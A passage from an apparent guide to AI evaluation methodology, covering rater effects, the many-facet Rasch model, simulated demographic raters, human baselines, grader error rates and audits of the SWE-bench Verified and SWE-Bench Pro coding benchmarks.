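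1. Draw conversations at random with replacement, so that the same one can come up twice.
2. Draw raters in the same way, and collect each one's verdicts on all the drawn conversations. These verdicts are the reference.
3. Keep the conversations and draw a new set of raters. Their verdicts stand in for model A, which therefore judges just as people do.
4. Create model B in the same way, but randomly alter 30% of its verdicts. B is now worse than A by design.
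5. Take the majority verdict on each conversation, and calculate how much more often A matches the reference than B does.
6. Repeat all this 1,000 times to see how much A's lead varies.
7. Repeat it again with A's and B's verdicts randomly mixed together, so that any lead is due to chance. The p-value is the proportion of these chance leads that exceed the leads from step 6.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version that didn't track raters. It drew verdicts separately for each conversation, so a severe rater who was drawn once was no more likely than any other rater to be drawn again.

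With 5,000 ratings, 40 for each of 125 conversations, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 without tracking and 0.045 with it. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a team would reach the same conclusion either way, but 0.045 is much closer to the threshold. Tracking matters more when the models are closer. When the researchers altered only 20% of B's verdicts, the version without tracking detected A's lead in accuracy with 25,000 ratings, while the version with tracking didn't detect it even with 50,000.

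Pandita and colleagues also used a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

These figures are too uncertain to use as quotas. Model B's mistakes are random, whereas a real model tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. For each budget, the published results use the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value, which a team planning a study wouldn't know in advance. The advice to prefer more items when measuring accuracy fits the social media comments, where one rater per item worked best, but not DICES, where 40 per item did. On a metric that compares average verdicts, 1,000 DICES ratings were enough, but only when 100 raters scored each of ten conversations, and ten conversations can't cover 16 kinds of safety problem.

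A better plan is to run a pilot and resample its ratings at several possible sizes, keeping each person's ratings together. The team also needs to plan how many different people to recruit. If there are 100 items, ten people who each rate all of them provide ten ratings per item, and so do 50 people who each rate 20. A team learns much more about a population from the second arrangement because of the design effect.

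### The many-facet Rasch model

Some rater effects remain however carefully a team recruits. The many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to the news summaries, tries to subtract them afterwards. In symbols, the equation given earlier in words is:

log(P_k ÷ P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

- P_k is the probability that rater j gives output n a score of k on criterion i, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. The logarithm is the natural one.
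- θ_n (theta) is the quality of the output, which is what the team wants to know.
- δ_i (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion. It is higher for criteria on which most outputs score badly.
- ρ_j (rho) is the rater's severity.
- τ_jk (tau) is the rater's threshold between the two scores. These thresholds can describe someone who, for example, rarely uses the ends of the scale.

If an output has quality 1 and the criterion's difficulty and the threshold are both zero, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for a rater with severity +0.5. The odds of the higher score are e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, which is a 62% chance. For a rater with severity −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 and the chance is 82%. Both percentages assume that the rater gives one of the two scores.

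An output of quality 2 would also have an 82% chance with the severe rater, since 2 − 0.5 is 1.5. A high score can therefore come from a good output or a lenient rater, and you can't tell which from the equation alone. To separate the two, raters must score some of the same outputs. Suppose Ana again scores model A and Ben scores model B, and B scores a point higher. If both also score the same 20 outputs and Ben's scores are a point higher on those too, his leniency explains the gap. If they give those outputs the same scores, B is probably better.

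Raters can overlap indirectly. If Ana and Ben both score some outputs, and Ben and Chloe both score others, the model can be used to compare Ana with Chloe, but each link adds error. If the difference between two raters' scores for the same output has a standard deviation of 1, 20 shared outputs give an estimate of their difference in severity with a standard error of 0.22. Across a chain of three such links, the standard error rises to 0.39. A practical solution is to have everyone score one common set of outputs and assign the rest at random.

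In the news-summary data, one of the two systems that rose to the top after the correction had severe raters, including one who kept to the middle of the scale. An intermediate analysis without terms for the raters had moved this system up only one place, still behind T5, so the rest of its rise came from adding those terms. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. It fitted each system separately and used only four criteria, and many summaries had scores from just one person.

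A corrected score is still an estimate based on these raters' judgments. The model measures each rater's severity relative to the others, so if all but one rater miss a bug, the buggy output can still get a high θ. The rater who ran the code and gave it a 1 will look severe, and the correction will partly cancel the only well-informed score.

The model also assumes that a rater is equally severe towards everything. In the news-summary data, the same rater's estimated severity varied between systems, though some of that variation is noise from small samples. Sachdeva and Boudol tested the assumption on nine language models that rated hateful comments. They checked whether each language model was unusually strict or lenient about comments aimed at particular groups, such as Muslims or gay people. They found significant differences in 82 of 126 combinations of language model and group, which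 a single severity estimate for each rater can't correct.

They recommend treating a poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the property being measured, instead of adding terms until the model fits. For example, the nine language models agreed well on whether comments called for violence, with an alpha of 0.758, but checking agreement alone would have missed a problem with the question. Its thresholds were out of order, so its answer options didn't work as steps on one scale.

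Whether to correct for raters' severity depends on what the score is meant to measure. If older people are stricter about safety and the team treats this as error, the correction should remove the difference. But if the score is meant to represent the public, that difference is part of what it should measure. A team should publish the raw and corrected rankings together. If the rankings differ, the team should have new raters score the outputs responsible for the difference.

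### Simulating demographic raters with language models

Researchers may want to ask a language model to answer for members of a group that is hard to recruit. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, and compared the answers with the judgments of at least 50 people from each group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments.

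That is a low bar, because if 70% of women find a comment toxic, the average of three to five women's verdicts will typically be off by 20 to 26 points. The comparison therefore reflects how imprecise an average from so few raters is, as well as how good the models are.

If women and men mostly agree, a model can also do well at this task by guessing what people in general think, without knowing anything specific about women. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether models could predict the differences between groups on particular comments. For men and non-binary people, human guessers significantly outperformed most of the models. On DICES, they tested one model, and its error grew as groups became smaller or more specific. Those are the groups a team is most likely to want a substitute for.

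Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, reached a more negative conclusion with 23 open-weight models. They gave the models demographic profiles and compared the models' answers with human ratings of offensiveness and politeness from POPQUORN and of intimacy from another dataset. Without a profile, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Profiles improved the match for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. For instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, the average effect was close to zero, but profiles improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others.

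The largest losses were on offensiveness. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black rater moved their answers further from those of Black raters. The extra distance was equivalent to shifting about 30% of the answers by one point on the five-point scale. The table shows how far groups differed from the average of all raters, and how far the profile moved the models.

| Group | Real difference in offensiveness ratings, in points | Shift caused by the profile, in points |
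|---|---|---|
| Black raters | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers a stereotype of the group as easily offended. The evidence is better for women than for Black raters. In the earlier refit of POPQUORN, a similar gap was uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the real difference could easily be 0.32. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters. But the larger ones benefited no more from profiles than the smaller ones, so we can't assume that the best current models have solved the problem.

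Other results are mixed. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) gave a small model demographic profiles to use when rating the safety of AI-generated images. The correlation between the model's ratings and those of the matching groups rose from 0.024 to 0.23, which the paper calls a "small but inconsistent improvement". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found moderate agreement between simulated and human ratings, and the best way to combine the two varied by dataset.

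Simulated people also vary too little. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models each survey question 50 times under the same persona. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. Fifty simulated raters with the same profile may therefore provide little more information than one, and any margin of error that counts them as 50 people will be far too small. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that even when answers to each question vary realistically, a simulation can combine them into unrealistic respondents. This matters if a team wants to know, for example, whether the people who find a reply rude also find it unsafe.

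Kim's survey experiment suggests a more modest use. One method started from the simulated result for a group and updated it with real answers:

estimate = (y + κp) ÷ (n + κ)

Here p is the simulated proportion who use a service, n is the number of real respondents from the group, and y is how many of them use it. The parameter κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's kappa) sets how many real respondents the simulation counts as. If the group has no real respondents, y and n are zero and the estimate is p, however much data there is from other groups. The average error for such groups was 14.4 points whether the survey had 50 respondents or 800.

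Kim then added the simulated results to the multilevel model as another predictor, with their weight estimated from the real answers. With 50 respondents, this reduced the average error for missing groups from 11.1 points to 8.3 with simulations from Gemini and to 10.3 with simulations from another model, EXAONE. Kim devised this method after seeing the main results, so it should be tested again on new data.

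The simulations also had no personas under 19, so their "teens" were all 19, while the survey's teens were aged 10 to 19. No statistical adjustment would have revealed this gap unless someone checked the ages.

A team can reasonably use simulated raters to find items on which groups may disagree, or as a predictor alongside real ratings. It shouldn't count them towards the number of raters, or use them as the only evidence about a small group. Amin and colleagues also point out that some decisions need the participation of the people they affect, and even a correct prediction of what those people would say doesn't replace their participation.

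### What to publish about raters

Readers can't tell whose judgment a score represents unless the team publishes some facts about its raters. Fleisig and colleagues and Díaz and colleagues both propose lists of what to document. Together with the problems described so far, they suggest publishing:

- whose judgment the score should represent, and which views the team deliberately sought or screened out
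- where the raters came from, what screening they went through, and how many people the team later excluded and why
- the number of people, the number of ratings each one gave, and how the team assigned items to them
- the size and result of each demographic group, with margins of error that allow for repeated ratings by the same person
- the score before and after any reweighting or correction, with the source of the population figures
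- every individual rating, with a random ID for the rater
- how many of the ratings, if any, came from a language model
- what the raters earned, and what they knew about the purpose and risks of the task
- the date of the ratings and any plan to update them, since slang and social norms change.

Pay affects who takes part and how carefully they can work. Díaz and colleagues cite estimates that median pay on Mechanical Turk is roughly $2 an hour, and a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Raters who fear rejection have a reason to guess what the client wants to hear, which is a problem if the client wants the raters' own opinions.

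A useful report of the invented comparison between models A and B could be short: "Of 3,300 US raters, 70% were under 45. Model A won 60% of votes from this group and 40% from older raters. It won 54% overall, or 48% (95% interval 46–50%) after weighting by age to match our users." Readers can use these numbers to redo the weighting for a different population.

Publishing individual ratings together with demographics can reveal who the raters are. The experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues showed that a rare combination of characteristics can be enough to identify someone. A colleague or relative could recognize a rater this way and learn what that person thinks about religion or race. Broader categories reduce the risk, but they make it harder for other researchers to check claims about small groups. One compromise is to publish the ratings with broad categories and give the detailed version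 only to researchers who agree to protect it. Raters should know about these plans before they start, and Díaz and colleagues ask teams to state whether raters can withdraw their data later.

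## Deciding when pass-fail scoring makes rater effects irrelevant

A team that scores code with unit tests has no raters to recruit, correct or document. If Ana and Chloe each run the same test on the same median function, both get "fail", whatever they think of the explanation that came with it. It helps to write down what each kind of score depends on:

human score = g(output, rater, instructions to the rater)

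pass-fail verdict = f(output)

Here g and f stand for whatever process produces the score. A rater's age, politics or severity can change a score only through the rater term, and the wording of the question can change it only through the instructions term. The second line contains neither term, so identical outputs get identical verdicts. Raters therefore have no effect on the verdict, even in a small sample with no statistical correction.

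This argument is about the verdict on an output that already exists. The output has its own causes:

output = model(task, prompt, user, chance)

People write the task, the prompt and f, and in some evaluations a person is the user. These people's backgrounds and choices can affect a model's score even though nobody rates anything.

### Four conditions

The argument holds only if f is a fixed function of the output, so the team has to settle the criterion before seeing any outputs. Suppose model A's median function crashes on an empty list, and the team then decides that empty lists were an unfair test. The team's opinion of A's output has changed the verdict, just as a lenient rater's would. If a test is faulty, the team should repair it and rescore every model with the repaired version.

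Such repairs can change scores noticeably. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. When exact numbers in the answer key were replaced with acceptable ranges, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4 out of 100. The new key may well be fairer, but scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

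Selecting questions by looking at model outputs causes a similar problem. When several questions cited the same web page, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This probably lowers those three models' scores more than other models' scores.

The procedure must also return the same verdict every time, or the team must measure how often it doesn't. Unit tests can give inconsistent results if they depend on a network connection or the time of day. SimpleQA's grader is itself a language model, which compares each answer with the key. To find answers that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each answer, with its randomness set unusually high, and read the answers whose grades varied most. One answer gave 180 as the number of stars an astronomer could classify in an hour, while the key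 gave 200. They then rewrote the grader's instructions, so instructions can still affect this kind of automatic scoring.

For routine use, a team can regrade stored outputs at the normal settings. If it regrades 300 outputs and no verdict changes, the true rate of changes is probably below 1%.

Overruling the grader selectively can bias a comparison. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly fails five correct answers from each, so both score 55. If A's developer reviews only A's failures and reverses the five mistakes, A wins 60 to 55. In a fair review, reviewers check passes and failures from both models without knowing which model produced each answer.

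Finally, the claim has to be limited to what the procedure checks, such as whether a function returns the right median for eight particular lists. A broader claim that the model writes good code depends on whether the tests are a valid measure of good code, and people may disagree about that as much as raters disagree about scores.

### Rater effects on questions with right answers

A human score can depend on the rater even when the question has a right answer, because people differ in how accurately they find it.

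Pei and Jurgens tested this with a reading-comprehension task in POPQUORN, the dataset that also contains the offensiveness ratings. In the task, 459 people each answered about ten questions by highlighting words in a passage, and some questions had no answer. They scored each response with F1, which combines the share of highlighted words that are in the answer key with the share of the key's words that the person highlighted. If the key is "Paris" and someone highlights "in Paris", F1 is 0.67.

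Their regression, like their analysis of offensiveness, had no baseline for individual raters. The last column of the table shows roughly what happens to five of the gaps if the ICC is again 0.2, which gives a design effect of 2.8.

| Comparison | Gap in F1 | Gap ÷ standard error, as published | Same ratio with an ICC of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree and high school | +0.060 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
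| Ages 50–54 and 18–25 | +0.116 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Black and Asian raters | −0.092 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Hispanic and Asian raters | −0.149 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| White and Asian raters | −0.062 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Three of the gaps stay at about 2 or above, but the regression tested 16 differences, so one could easily reach that level by chance. The evidence that accuracy varies between groups is therefore moderate.

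A lower F1 doesn't necessarily mean worse comprehension either. When Pei and Jurgens read a sample of the errors, they found that people had mostly located the right answer but highlighted too many words. An instruction to highlight as little as possible might have narrowed the gaps. In 8 of 50 imperfect responses they checked, the raters had found the correct answer and the answer key was wrong. They also write that the key was "only correct in 12 out of 50" cases, which could mean that it was usually wrong or that in 12 cases only the key was right. They mention unequal access to education as a possible cause of the gaps, but acknowledge that their survey can't test causes.

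In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) found a group difference in a task with even less room for opinion. They had 210 Mechanical Turk workers, 30 from each of seven ethnic groups, draw boxes around the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street scenes. They measured accuracy as the area shared by the worker's box and the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the worker's box is 10 pixels too far to the right, the result is 0.82.

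Accuracy varied with the workers' ethnicity (p = 0.01) but not significantly with their sex. Ethnicity accounted for about 8% of the variation between workers. Unlike the POPQUORN regression, this test appears to have counted people instead of individual images, so a few workers' habits are less likely to explain the result.

People had also drawn the reference boxes, which might have favored workers with similar habits. Haliburton and colleagues checked this by using boxes from a randomly chosen worker in each group as the reference, and their conclusions didn't change. But the analysis included only ethnicity and sex. If workers from one ethnic group more often lived in a particular country, used small screens or had less practice, the resulting difference would look like an effect of ethnicity. Haliburton and colleagues warn against concluding that some groups are better at labeling in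 general.

If such labels are used as an answer key, the verdicts depend on who drew the boxes, just as accuracy in the video-clip study depended on whose labels were used.

### Who writes the questions

The people who write a test can affect scores even if every answer in the key is right. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They suspect one person wrote these, but OpenAI didn't release the contributors' IDs. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) counts 117 and attributes them to a single contributor, which is a firmer claim than the public data seem to support.

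This person's choice of topic has little effect on the overall score. Their questions make up 2.7% of the test, so answering every date correctly adds at most 2.7 points. The choice matters more for claims about coverage. Zahra and colleagues found that 8.4% of the test's questions concern the Global South, but this falls to 5.4% without the Colombian ones. These counts are more reliable than the paper's scores for cultural bias, because its two coders agreed less than chance would predict on some parts of the scoring scheme.

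MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has a larger cultural component. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, had 200 people examine a sample of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By majority vote, 28% of the questions did. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and technology. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

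A question about US accounting rules has the same right answer in Nairobi as in New York. If a model does well on such questions in Swahili, it can answer questions about US accounting in Swahili, but an evaluator can't conclude that it would be useful to an accountant in Kenya.

Singh and colleagues also report that cultural questions change which models rank highest. They ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, then on the cultural questions and the remaining questions separately. On average, 5.7 models changed rank from the full-sample ranking on the cultural questions, and 3.4 did on the others. Some of this difference is expected because the other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so rankings based on them will resemble the full ranking. The ranking on cultural questions is also noisier because there are only 792 of them, and over half come from the humanities.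 A fairer comparison would measure how much the ranks change on random sets of 792 questions with the same mix of subjects.

Deciding which questions are cultural is itself a rating task. Singh and colleagues' raters disagreed most about a subject called Moral Scenarios. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) applies similar labels to questions originally written in five languages. It reports generally high agreement between its raters, but the level varied across languages.

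Most test developers say little about the question writers. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) reviewed the papers behind 30 popular tests. People had written or labeled questions for 29 of them, but 17 of those papers gave no demographic information about them, and none of the 29 gave their age, gender or ethnicity. In one test of common sense, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", while 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Without demographic information, Kraft and colleagues couldn't test whether the writers' backgrounds explain such patterns.

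A model can also learn the habits of the people who write the questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) showed that language models could recognize who wrote a question if that person had written many. A model trained on questions from a few prolific writers may then do better on their new questions than on anyone else's. The paper's remedy is to include test questions from people who wrote none of the training data.

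### Comparisons with human performance

Many evaluations compare a model's score with a human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same test. An automatic grader can apply the same criteria to the model's and people's answers, but the baseline still depends on who took the test and under what conditions.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how viewing conditions affected people's accuracy on 960 questions about images, taken from ten existing tests. In the hardest condition, people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and their accuracy was 66.9%. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, and their accuracy was 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people in the hardest condition but only 6 scored higher than people in the easiest, although the models' answers were the same in both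 comparisons.

The number of answer options also affects accuracy. For 192 of the questions, Kang and colleagues compared a two-option version with the original, which usually had more options. Accuracy in the easiest condition fell from 73.6% with two options to 57.8% in the original format. Much of this drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew 47% of the answers in the two-option version and 44% in the original, where a guess succeeds about a quarter of the time. A model tested with four options should therefore not be compared with people who had two.

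Recruitment can make as much difference as the test conditions. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Local students with expertise in English scored 80.8%, crowdworkers who described themselves as experts scored 68.5%, and other crowdworkers 69.0%. A model that scored 75% would be better or worse than humans depending on which group the researchers reported. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers didn't understand what kind of expertise the recruiters meant.

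The rules for the human participants also determine what the comparison means:

| | AppSci-Bench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Build an AI agent | Design and interpret research experiments |
| Preparation | None described | 4–16 hours of paid reading |
| Help from AI | An AI coding assistant | A coding model, but no AI help with design or interpretation |
| Baseline | Each of two attempts, shown separately | The best of at least two attempts |

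The human baseline in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) is people with an AI assistant, while in *TasteVal* (2026) it is the best of several specialists who had to make the research decisions themselves. Taking the best attempt raises the baseline even if everyone is equally skilled. With two independent attempts whose scores follow a bell curve, the better one averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

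Readers often can't tell what a human baseline represents. Kang and colleagues examined the reports behind 101 tests of image understanding and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

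### When people talk to the model

In an interactive test, the user helps to produce the output. τ-Bench, for example, simulates customer service at a shop. As in Im's study, a program checks the final database, and it also checks whether the agent's messages contain the required information. A language model usually plays the customer, but for *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria instead. Each person attempted 4 of 18 tasks, such as returning an order, and everyone used the same GPT-4o agent.

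The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the White participants and 39.4% with the Black participants.

| Age | Success with White speakers of Standard American English | Success with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
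| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

The overall gap remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. If conversations by the same person had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.2, the gap would still be about 2.7 times its standard error. The apparent decline with age among Black participants is much less certain, because only 22 of them were 55 or over.

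The agent's success rate with people aged 18–34 was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. The differences between countries weren't statistically significant. But with only about 40 people in each group, the margin of error for comparing two countries is roughly 14 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The grader applied the same rule to everyone, so these gaps arose in the conversations and aren't rater effects. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user, 24% to the agent and most of the rest to both. The score counts all of them against the agent. The two US groups differed in both race and dialect, so the study can't show whether dialect, race or something else caused the gap. It also tested only one agent, so it can't show whether the gap is the same for every agent or varies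 between agents, which could change their ranking.

Replacing people with a simulated customer removes the demographic differences, but the team must then choose which model plays the customer. On all 115 of the shop's tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team should therefore report which model it used, and ideally try several.

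### Instructions for the model

With automatic scoring, only the instructions in the model's prompt matter. For example, a model that fails the median question by answering "13/2" instead of "6.5" might have passed if the prompt had asked for a decimal. A new prompt can change the score only by changing the answer, whereas new instructions for human raters can change the score of an existing answer.

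Instructions can also determine which answer is right. In MMLU's Moral Scenarios, the prompt specifies moral standards in the US. Without that detail, a model that applied another country's standards could fail some questions even if its reasoning was sound. Other prompts leave out such details, so a failure on them may reflect an underspecified task.

If people take the same test as a model, a team can give them the model's prompt. In *GAIN* (2026), people and models decided whether to comply with a rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision. Both were given the same instructions, except that people clicked a button and models returned their answer in a structured format. This rules out different wording as an explanation for a gap between people and models, although they may still interpret the same words differently.

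Prompts are much easier to test than rater instructions, since a team can run every model under several wordings without recruiting anyone. Kang and colleagues averaged each model's results over up to five prompts. As with alternative rater instructions, the team should publish the score for each version. If the top-scoring model changes with the prompt, the prompt closest to real use is the best guide.

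### Five tasks

The table applies the conditions to five common tasks. It assumes that the grader is reliable and that nobody overrules it.

| Task | Who or what gives the verdict | Can a rater change the verdict? | Where people still have influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix with unit tests | A program that runs the tests | No | Description of the bug, choice of tests |
| Multiple-choice exam | A program that compares answers with a key | No | Choice of questions, answer key, any human baseline |
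| Machine-checked proof | A proof checker | No | Formal statement of the theorem |
| Summary | A person or an LLM judge | Yes | Choice of raters, instructions, criteria |
| Safety of a reply | A person or an LLM judge | Yes | Choice of raters, instructions, safety policy |

Rater effects are most clearly irrelevant when a machine checks a proof. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. An accepted proof covers every case in the theorem, whereas unit tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. A person still has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning, for instance that a claim about all integers doesn't leave out the negative ones, but this can be done once, before any model attempts the proof.

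Rater effects are irrelevant to the claim that the bug fix passes the tests, but they matter if the claim is that the fix is easy to read or that the project's maintainers would accept it. They are also irrelevant to the number of correct answers on the exam. A claim that the model knows more medicine than doctors also depends on which doctors took the exam, whether they could look things up and how well the questions represent medical practice.

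A program can check parts of a summary, such as whether it has fewer than 100 words or contains a number that isn't in the original article. It can also count the words that the summary shares with one written by a person. That count will be the same every time, but a good summary that uses different words will get a low score. Deciding whether the summary includes the most important points still takes judgment, so the team needs to choose its raters and test its instructions. If the team uses an LLM as a judge, it needs to check the LLM as carefully as it would a human rater.

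Safety is the hardest of the five to automate, since people may disagree about what counts as safe as well as whether a reply meets that standard. Even with a detailed policy, someone has to decide what it allows. Some narrow rules don't need raters. For example, if a test gives the chatbot a fictional customer's address and forbids revealing it, a program can search each reply for the address. A team can then report how often the chatbot revealed the address in that form, but it would still need people to judge whether the other replies were safe.

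## Checking whether automated passes and failures are correct

A grader gives a false pass when it accepts a wrong attempt. For example, a test that uses only odd-length lists can pass a median function that fails on even-length ones. A false failure occurs when the grader rejects a right attempt, as when a strict answer key rejects the correct answer "13/2". More runs won't average out these mistakes, because a fixed grader usually repeats them.

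### How grader errors change a score

The observed pass rate depends on three quantities:

observed pass rate = s(1 − n) + (1 − s)p

- s is the true success rate, the share of attempts that are correct.
- n is the false-failure rate, the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects.
- p is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that it accepts.

The table shows what happens to four models on 1,000 tasks if n is 0.10 and p is 0.15.

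| True success rate | Correct attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | Observed pass rate | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 540 | 60 | 60% | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| 80% | 720 | 30 | 75% | 80 of 250 (32%) |
| 96% | 864 | 6 | 87% | 96 of 130 (74%) |
| 100% | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100 of 100 |

The weakest model's score is exactly right even though the grader misjudged 120 of its attempts, because the 60 false failures and 60 false passes cancel out. The score understates better models more, because they give the grader more correct attempts to reject and fewer wrong ones to accept. Most of the 96% model's failures are the grader's mistakes, so a team that studies them to learn where the model is weak will mainly find problems with the tests.

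A team that knows both error rates can solve the equation for s:

s = (observed pass rate − p) ÷ (1 − n − p)

An observed 75% then gives (0.75 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75, which is 80%. The correction depends on accurate error rates. If n were really 0.05, the true rate would be 75%, so a 5-point error in n changes the result by 5 points. Dividing by 0.75 also increases the margin of error by a third.

If the same n and p apply to every model, the errors shrink the gaps between models but keep them in order, as long as n and p add up to less than 1. Different error rates can reverse the order, as in this invented example:

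| Model | True success rate | n | p | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 61% |
| B | 65% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 67% |

The same effect appears in real data if a very crude grader counts every submitted code change as a success. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a change in every run, but its changes passed the project's tests in only 44% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a change in 70% of runs and passed the tests in 50% of all runs. The crude grader would rank GPT-5 far ahead. If we treat the project's tests as the truth, its false-pass rate is 100% for GPT-5 and 40% for Gemini.

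### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Mehta's bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, whose history shows how hard it is to find grader errors by reading the tests. The original SWE-bench (2023) turned resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs the tests that the developers added with their fix, along with older tests that check whether the rest of the code still works.

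Those tests weren't written to judge other people's solutions, and some rejected correct ones. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each task. The 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI was confident that only 5–10% of these were flawed, partly because of the three reviews.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a much worse result on February 23. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, that would be 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because false failures are concentrated among the tasks that a good model fails.

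The audit also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, presumably from training data. This memorization matters more when tests are too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's later history. A model that hadn't could write an equally good fix and fail, so the two models would have different false-failure rates.

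OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's page on the older benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro contains 731 tasks, which are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation of the benchmark that OpenAI had made less than five months earlier.

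An automated filter had read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and search the surrounding code for conventions that might settle an unclear instruction. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
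- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the task description, the tests and the reference solution, which is a known correct code change, before they looked at the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

Most of the broken tasks had at least one of four faults. In the table, the examples of strict tests and underspecified tasks come from OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified. The other two examples come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes Scale AI and Reflection AI's repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

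| Fault | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests enforce details of one particular solution | A test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description | False failure |
| An underspecified task leaves out requirements that the tests enforce | The description covers one bug, but the tests check the fixes for three | False failure |
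| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change | The tests check only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stores anything passes | False pass |
| A misleading description points to the wrong behavior | The description gives one type of input for a function, but the test uses another | False failure |

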